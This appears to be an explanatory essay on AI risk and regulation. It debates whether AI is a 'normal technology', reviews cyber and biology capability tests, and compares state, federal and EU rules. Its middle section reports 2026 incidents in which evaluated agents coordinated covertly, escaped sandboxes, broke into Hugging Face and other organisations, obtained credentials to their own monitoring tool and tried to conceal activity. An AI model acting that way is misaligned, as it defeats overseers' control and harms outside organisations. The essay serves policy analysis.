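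McKinsey's survey also found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year before. Large firms are adopting agents quite quickly, while the share reporting any effect on profit stays flat. That resembles the early decades of electric factories, but it could also be the start of a steep rise, and one year's survey can't show which.

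Employment shows little sign of upheaval either. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) notes that more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose work many expected AI to take over. National averages can hide heavy losses in small occupations, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have already suffered such losses.

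### Why an attacker need not wait

Thompson accepts this picture of jobs but not Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about danger. According to their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he considers AI unlike earlier general-purpose technologies because even its developers don't know all the risks that will emerge. They disagree with his conclusion, but they concede that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is one of the best reasons for it. A criminal can break into a company as soon as he has a tool that works, while the company has to buy a product, reorganise a department and satisfy its auditors before it can replace its accountants.

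Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* summarises a Financial Times column in which John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor argue that AI becomes dangerous at a much lower level of reliability than it needs to replace workers. An attacker's tool doesn't have to work every time. If it succeeds in half of its attempts to break into a company, an attacker who tries it on ten similar companies has a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. But a system that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time would still spoil about four jobs in ten. The unreliability that slows adoption therefore gives much less protection against attack, though it gives some because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

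AI can also give people the ability to carry out attacks without the long training this used to take. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone and many virus researchers could make a biological weapon. It argues that such crimes are rare because the training that provides the skill also instils a code of ethics. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Schneier expects this to fail in the long run as people run smaller, open models on their own computers.

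Narayanan and Kapoor also think refusals are a weak defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic and OpenAI models released within about two months of it, and found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws.

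Neither side expects to keep these abilities away from attackers for long. Narayanan and Kapoor are less alarmed because they think defenders can gain more from the same abilities. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one, yet they are now used mainly for defense. Software makers have better access to their own code than outsiders do, and can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

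This argument works well for Google and Microsoft but is weaker for a rural hospital. Before the hospital can benefit, someone has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a repair, and the hospital has to install it on machines it may not be able to switch off. Those are the slow organisational steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their economic argument. If diffusion is slow, defences will also spread slowly, while attackers move faster. In their reply to Thompson, they acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they recall a period in the internet's history when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Slow adoption is therefore not evidence of safety, and for badly defended organisations it may be a sign of danger.

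However, criminals face bottlenecks too. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that the hard part for them is turning a break-in into money. An AI system that is good at breaking in wouldn't solve that problem. That difficulty should limit crime for profit more than sabotage by a hostile government or by someone who just wants to do damage.

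### Control, and the meaning of "speculative"

People who fear catastrophe from AI often have in mind a system that does great harm although nobody wanted it to, rather than an attacker with bad intentions. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely. They think the important question is how much power, meaning the ability to change its environment, people give it. An organisation can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically when it crosses a set limit. It can also make important actions reversible, or use simple and reliable programs to supervise more capable ones. None of these measures requires a person cleverer than the machine. They wrote in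 the *guide*, also in 2025, that controlling AI in this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They expect companies to take these precautions largely out of self-interest, helped by regulation, and offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But three companies are a small sample, and crashes on public roads are hard to hide and easy to trace to the company responsible.

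The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough, partly because it expects systems far more intelligent than any person. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody needs a scale to know that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew. If a system were that much more intelligent than the people controlling it, they might not be able to foresee what their safeguards had to prevent.

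Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might turn out to be zero and that research could show whether it is. They put it in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or was not on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on decisions people have not made yet, which no observation can reveal.

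Narayanan and Kapoor think it might be zero because organisations extend trust gradually. In the classic thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They ask the reader to imagine a robot with an easier task, fetching paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took commands so literally would therefore never gain control of anything important.

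The difficulty with this argument is that a system might behave well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to detect deception. These methods may be enough, but that depends on how future research goes.

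A risk can also be speculative without being small. Astronomers had good reason to take the asteroid YR4 seriously when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 2%, because they didn't yet know whether it would. They could watch it without making a collision more likely, whereas developers learn how more capable systems behave by building and running them. The risk of learning this way is tolerable if bad behaviour appears while its consequences are still minor. The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether it does.

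### What tests say about danger

Biology provides the best evidence for the reassuring view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a bioattacker needs more than information, including materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on producing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

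Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots of that time could turn most novices into virologists. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists and doesn't directly apply to newer models. There seems to be no comparable trial of models from 2026.

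Cyberattacks require no laboratory, and the test results for them are more worrying. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. In May it reported that a newer version had done so in six of ten. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to the many organisations with weak security.

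On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The framework as published in 2025 reserves that level for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and a company can gain attention by calling its model powerful. But the rating also led OpenAI to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities, which suggests that it was not only seeking attention.

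### The incidents of 2026

Events outside the laboratory are better evidence than tests, and several began as tests that went wrong. The most serious was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's openly available AI research. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with nearly 900 security puzzles, about a fifth of which no model had ever solved, according to The New Indian Express's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated on site and found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

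No person directed the attack. Early reports, such as *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (McGee, 2026), suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) explains that agents in separate runs of the evaluation had been communicating and coordinating.

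OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's executives later said agents had been working together for months before the attack. During an earlier training run, agents had gained access to the internet within two weeks, and staff noticed only when a server crashed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face announced it. Some days later, agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

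Other companies reported similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by an Israeli firm, Irregular Security, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. India's cyber-incident agency announced that AI companies had told it that models under evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations, according to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, which also describes a group of agents that bombarded a Chinese mapping service with requests.

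| Target | What happened | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents under test took part in a break-in | The company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure |
| Three organisations | Anthropic models broke in during evaluations | Unauthorised access; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| Indian organisations, number and names undisclosed | Models under evaluation reached live systems | Models read business records, including personal and confidential data |
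| Amap, Alibaba's mapping service | Agents, reportedly part of a test, made more than 2,600 attempts to copy its data | None reported |

The incidents caused limited damage. Hugging Face had to do expensive repairs, and strangers' confidential records passed through systems not authorized to receive them. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no hospital, bank or power grid was shut down. McGee wrote in July that death caused by an AI agent "isn't really a thing", leaving aside military uses and suicides linked to chatbots. None of the incidents was close in scale to a catastrophe, in the sense of mass deaths or many billions of dollars in losses.

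Deliberate misuse is harder to measure. The Indian agency also found criminals using publicly available AI hacking tools against Indian targets, and said the time between first entry and final damage had fallen from days to a few hours. In November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* a growing number of computer failures that the systems' owners insisted were not cyberattacks. Some of those denials are presumably true, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

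Many security specialists blame the companies more than the technology for the test incidents. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that his firm had set up the barriers around its tests incorrectly and fixed the problem within a day. He puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade at very close to zero. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the important issues.

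This criticism is justified, but it explains only how the models got onto the internet, not what they did there. Jeremy Howard's comparison of models to word processors fits these agents badly, because a word processor connected to the internet by mistake doesn't break into another company. Whether the agents "wanted" anything also matters little, since Hugging Face would have had the same repairs to do either way.

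Nobody intended harm in the tests, but the incidents are also relevant to malicious use. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, warned that attackers would soon deploy swarms of agents on purpose, with advantages that the agents in the July incident lacked (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*). Unlike a developer testing a model, who has some interest in containing it, an attacker would give it internet access from the start.

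### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

The 2025 essay accounts least well for harm that begins before deployment. It treated AI's benefits and risks as arising mainly when organisations deploy a system, and expected a system to prove itself in unimportant settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was still being tested, so the dangerous behaviour occurred during the process that was supposed to weed it out.

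In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published a response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It admits that the original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It also admits that they underestimated how uneven AI progress can be, and so how fast AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they want urgent action, including making companies legally liable for what their AI agents do.

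They still defend the framework. They argue that existing control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI didn't use them. That supports their claim that the systems of 2026 can be controlled. It somewhat weakens their claim that self-interest would lead companies to control them, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment. They also no longer describe control as easy. They say that the problem of controlling AI agents remains unsolved, and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

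They also find support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, the expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it becomes disastrous. The agents hid their traces badly, the public learned of their behaviour while the harm was still small, and the reaction was fierce. All of this is true, and it is the strongest point in favour of their position after the summer.

It depends on somebody noticing, though. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, but in the Indian cases none of the affected organisations seems to have realised anything was wrong until the AI companies told the authorities. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of OpenAI's agents had explored ways to alter or conceal their activity. They did it badly, but later agents may do it better, and nobody can count the incidents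 that have gone undetected.

Several people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, have compared the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant only to measure the size of the network, but an error in his code made it spread out of control and infect some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* is optimistic about the comparison because the worm's harmless purpose and domestic culprit gave institutions a chance to prepare for malicious attacks. But later worms caused billions of dollars in damage before defences improved. Anyone who expects AI to repeat that history is predicting large losses, and can't also say that AI carries no serious risk.

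## What rules written for AI require and what they cost

Accepting that AI could cause large losses leaves open what the law should do about it. By December 2026 the options ranged from a one-page promise to a power to stop a company from training a model. They differ in which companies must comply, what those companies must do, and what happens if they don't.

### Voluntary promises

The lightest option is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point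 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further promise, which seems to respond to the summer's break-ins, to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Public companies already have similar controls for their accounts, but accountants check those accounts against common standards. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a model could pass one company's audit and fail another's. No agency can fine a company for ignoring the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that some executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would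 have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

In June, the administration took a similar approach to testing. In an executive order, it asked developers to give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

### Published safety plans

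California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to require safety disclosures from the developers of frontier models. It applies to any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for "large" developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy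 of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. SB 53 therefore does not cover cases like Adam Raine's, which it leaves to the courts.

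Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Such deception is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool in July might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute how much they added to the risk.

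The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, which is hardly a deterrent by itself.

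Because each company writes the framework it must obey, it has a reason to keep the framework vague. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is already happening. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

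The better argument for SB 53 is that it produces evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the California law as a way to reduce that dilemma. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, officials check the claims, and legislators learn what a stricter law should contain. This answers the argument for "strategic forbearance" quite well, since a government that waits doesn't learn much about what happens inside companies.

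New York's RAISE Act originally required a yearly independent audit and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 they removed both provisions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53. But New York allows less time for incident reports than California and higher fines for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power that California didn't give its agency.

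Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires yearly independent audits, an idea that New York had dropped. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described and fixed the problems it found. That would help catch companies that write one document for the law and follow another in practice. Audits would help less if a company's framework promised very little, because the auditor would have little to check.

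### European duties

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties.

Heavier requirements apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

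| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| **Revenue threshold for the main duties** | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |
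| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power to withdraw a dangerous model** | No | No | Yes |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe the European Commission a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But companies still do most of the testing themselves in Europe, and a large fine is useful only if officials can recognise bad testing.

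### Licensed inspectors

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to publish information about the models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The requirements would increase with the developer's size. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements. Under the June draft on which the bill is based, the Commerce Department would oversee the verification organisations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

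The bill sets a public standard that catastrophic risk must be adequately mitigated, but it does not prescribe how to test for this. Licensed inspectors would compete to develop better testing methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

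Competition could also make the inspections worse. If developers choose their inspectors, they may prefer lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax inspector might keep its licence for years before anyone discovered its poor work. A government laboratory could detect it sooner through random re-testing.

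The bill's drawback, for people who prefer state laws, is that it would preempt some of them. The June draft would override state laws on how companies build models but leave state laws on the use of AI in place. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Trahan's office, federal law would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, Obernolte hoped for a vote by the end of the year. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January, he will have to reintroduce it.

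Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A similar body for AI could pay enough to hire specialists and could change its tests faster than Congress can amend a statute.

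FINRA has power because a broker generally can't do business with the public without joining. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer that disliked a decision could resign and release its model anyway. The proposal therefore seems to need a statute too, and without one it would be more like the White House Accord than FINRA.

### Power to stop a model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed heavier rules in June 2026. He had previously campaigned for transparency laws because he thought the risks were too uncertain to regulate precisely. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that this has changed, and compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Companies would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten the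 other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Amodei prefers the comparison with aeroplanes to the other two. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before the aircraft can carry passengers, and can ground it later. This model is demanding, and it depends on the people who do the checking being independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

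On 30 November Amodei proposed more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises in detail:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would make serious incidents public.
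2. A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models. The authorities could block an unacceptably dangerous model's release, or its internal training and use, through a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
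5. Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of those that didn't.

These rules would cover models that nobody has bought, which consumer law leaves out. Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they comply with it. That fits Shavell's conclusion that regulation and liability usually work best together.

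Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of some of these rules. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law, and safety and security research is exempt from the wait. Mowshowitz says that AI companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A statute could define "access", which a company can otherwise reinterpret after promising it.

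Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but ignores the need to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. His objection is a little unfair, because Amodei's June essay asks for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, though without giving details. An agency that can block a model could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

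### Regulation without an AI statute

The government can already block a model without any of these laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order suspending Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals.

Wilfully violating an export-control order can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Because export-control decisions often concern secrets and foreign governments, Congress exempted them from most of the usual rules for federal agencies, including public comment on new regulations and the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. An AI developer therefore has much less protection from an arbitrary order than a manufacturer of ordinary consumer products does.

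Le Pogam's objection is therefore also an argument for a statute. Officials who lack a law written for dangerous models will use whatever law they have, and its limits may have little to do with AI. Export controls are meant to keep a model from foreigners, but do little about an American criminal or an agent that escapes from an American laboratory. An AI statute could state the grounds for blocking a model, set a deadline for the decision and let the company appeal. But unless Congress also restricted the older power, a future administration could use it to bypass the new procedure whenever following that procedure was inconvenient.

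### Why compliance costs more for small companies

Much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't grow in proportion to a company's sales. A company needs one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. It may also need a lawyer to interpret the rule, an engineer to run the tests and an auditor to check them. A hypothetical cost of $2 million a year would take a larger share of a small company's sales than of a large one's.

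| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | 40% |
| $50 million | $2 million | 4% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | 0.01% |

A company with $5 million in revenue would probably have to close, sell itself or give up the product, while the rule would hardly affect its largest competitor. If the rule drove small companies out, the survivors could raise their prices and might even make more profit than before. Jeremy Howard's fear that only big businesses could afford to build general-purpose models is reasonable for a rule of this kind.

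If the rules apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, smaller companies don't pay the $2 million, and the rest pay at most 0.4% of their revenue. A company that crosses the threshold takes on the whole cost at once, but few would turn away customers to avoid a charge that small. Small companies that build products on someone else's frontier model might pay a little through higher prices. If a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the whole cost, it would add 40 cents to a customer's $100 bill.

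Complying with a second state's law should also cost less than complying with the first. New York copied California's framework requirement, so Cooley's lawyers think a developer can use one compliance programme for both, adjusted for New York's shorter deadlines and ownership disclosures. Each state will also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if it designates one. The "patchwork" of state laws therefore costs frontier developers less than the number of state AI bills suggests, although New York's regulator could make the two laws diverge.

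The heavier proposals would cost far more than $2 million. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work during 2026 and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. If 100 such people cost $500,000 each per year, the total is $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $500 million. A threshold high enough for a rule that requires publishing a safety plan may be too low for one that requires this much work, which is a reason to have several levels of duty, as the FRONTIER Act does.

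### Who falls below the threshold

The California legislature knew that its threshold was imperfect. It wrote in SB 53's opening findings that it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, when "additional legislation may be needed".

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework. The requirement can also take up to a year to reach a fast-growing company, because it depends on revenue from the previous calendar year. SB 53 still requires these companies to publish basic information and report incidents. But its penalty clause applies only to large developers, as the California Legislature's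 analysis shows, so a smaller company would not risk a fine under the law for failing to report an incident.

Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large technology company can't avoid the main duties by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with no sales, as it might do to limit its liability.

The threshold based on computing power also has gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one, and the cheaper model may gain much of the other's ability with far less computation. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law doesn't. As methods improve, ordinary training will also need less computation to produce the same abilities. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them, because the final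 bill dropped an earlier plan to let the Attorney General do it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

These gaps matter because the small developers that a revenue threshold exempts have little to lose in a lawsuit, so liability barely deters them either. If their models catch up with the frontier, neither lawsuits nor regulators will be able to influence them.

New York's original law avoided part of the problem by applying to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that can spend that much can usually afford $2 million for compliance, whether or not it has customers. Legislators replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, which made compliance simpler but exempted well-funded laboratories without products from the main duties.

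### What happened under the GDPR

People who expect AI rules to entrench large companies often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from Google to a solo app developer, with only minor relief for small firms. Two careful studies found that it hurt smaller companies.

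Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Losing an app that nobody opens does the public little harm, so the fall in new apps is more worrying. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and some of those that never appeared would have become popular. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the GDPR reduced both the use of apps and the benefit users get from them by about a third in the long run.

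This is a large effect, but the study has important limits. Apps reach users worldwide, so there was no comparable group of apps unaffected by the law, and the results depend heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may account for some of the decline. The estimate of users' losses excludes any gains in privacy. Some of the missing apps may have made money only by collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop.

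In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the GDPR took effect. In the week after, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from vendors that handle personal data and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

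By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely. The websites may have cut back in a panic and relaxed when few fines followed. The study shows that a privacy law can favour large companies quickly, but gives only limited evidence that it does so permanently. It also describes how a small vendor might comply perfectly and still lose customers, because a website finds it easier to trust Google's lawyers than to investigate an unfamiliar company. A simple calculation of compliance costs would miss this indirect effect.

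Both studies are good evidence against applying one expensive set of duties to every company that builds or uses AI. They are much less relevant to SB 53, which exempts small companies from its main requirements and imposes no duties on businesses that merely use a frontier model. They are more relevant to the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, because those rules will apply to many small firms from December 2027. The vendor study also suggests that if hospitals and banks in the United States come to treat a published safety framework as a sign of quality, they may avoid developers that the law doesn't require to have one.

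### Would review take too long?

David Sacks objects that requiring approval before release would slow the industry down. He calls such a system a "DMV for AI", after the state departments of motor vehicles where Americans queue for driving licences. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) names Sacks among those whose objections led Trump to postpone the June executive order, before the White House cut its review period from 90 days to 30.

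The objection applies only weakly to the state laws. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases a model, so the company doesn't have to wait for an official's approval. New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a visit to the DMV, but a company files it only once every two years, however many models it releases.

The objection is serious against a system like the one Amodei proposes. He wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay could use up a quarter to a half of that lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and an agency that had to review each of them from the beginning might soon have a backlog. Delay would also leave hospitals vulnerable for longer if the new model under review is better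 at finding flaws in their software.

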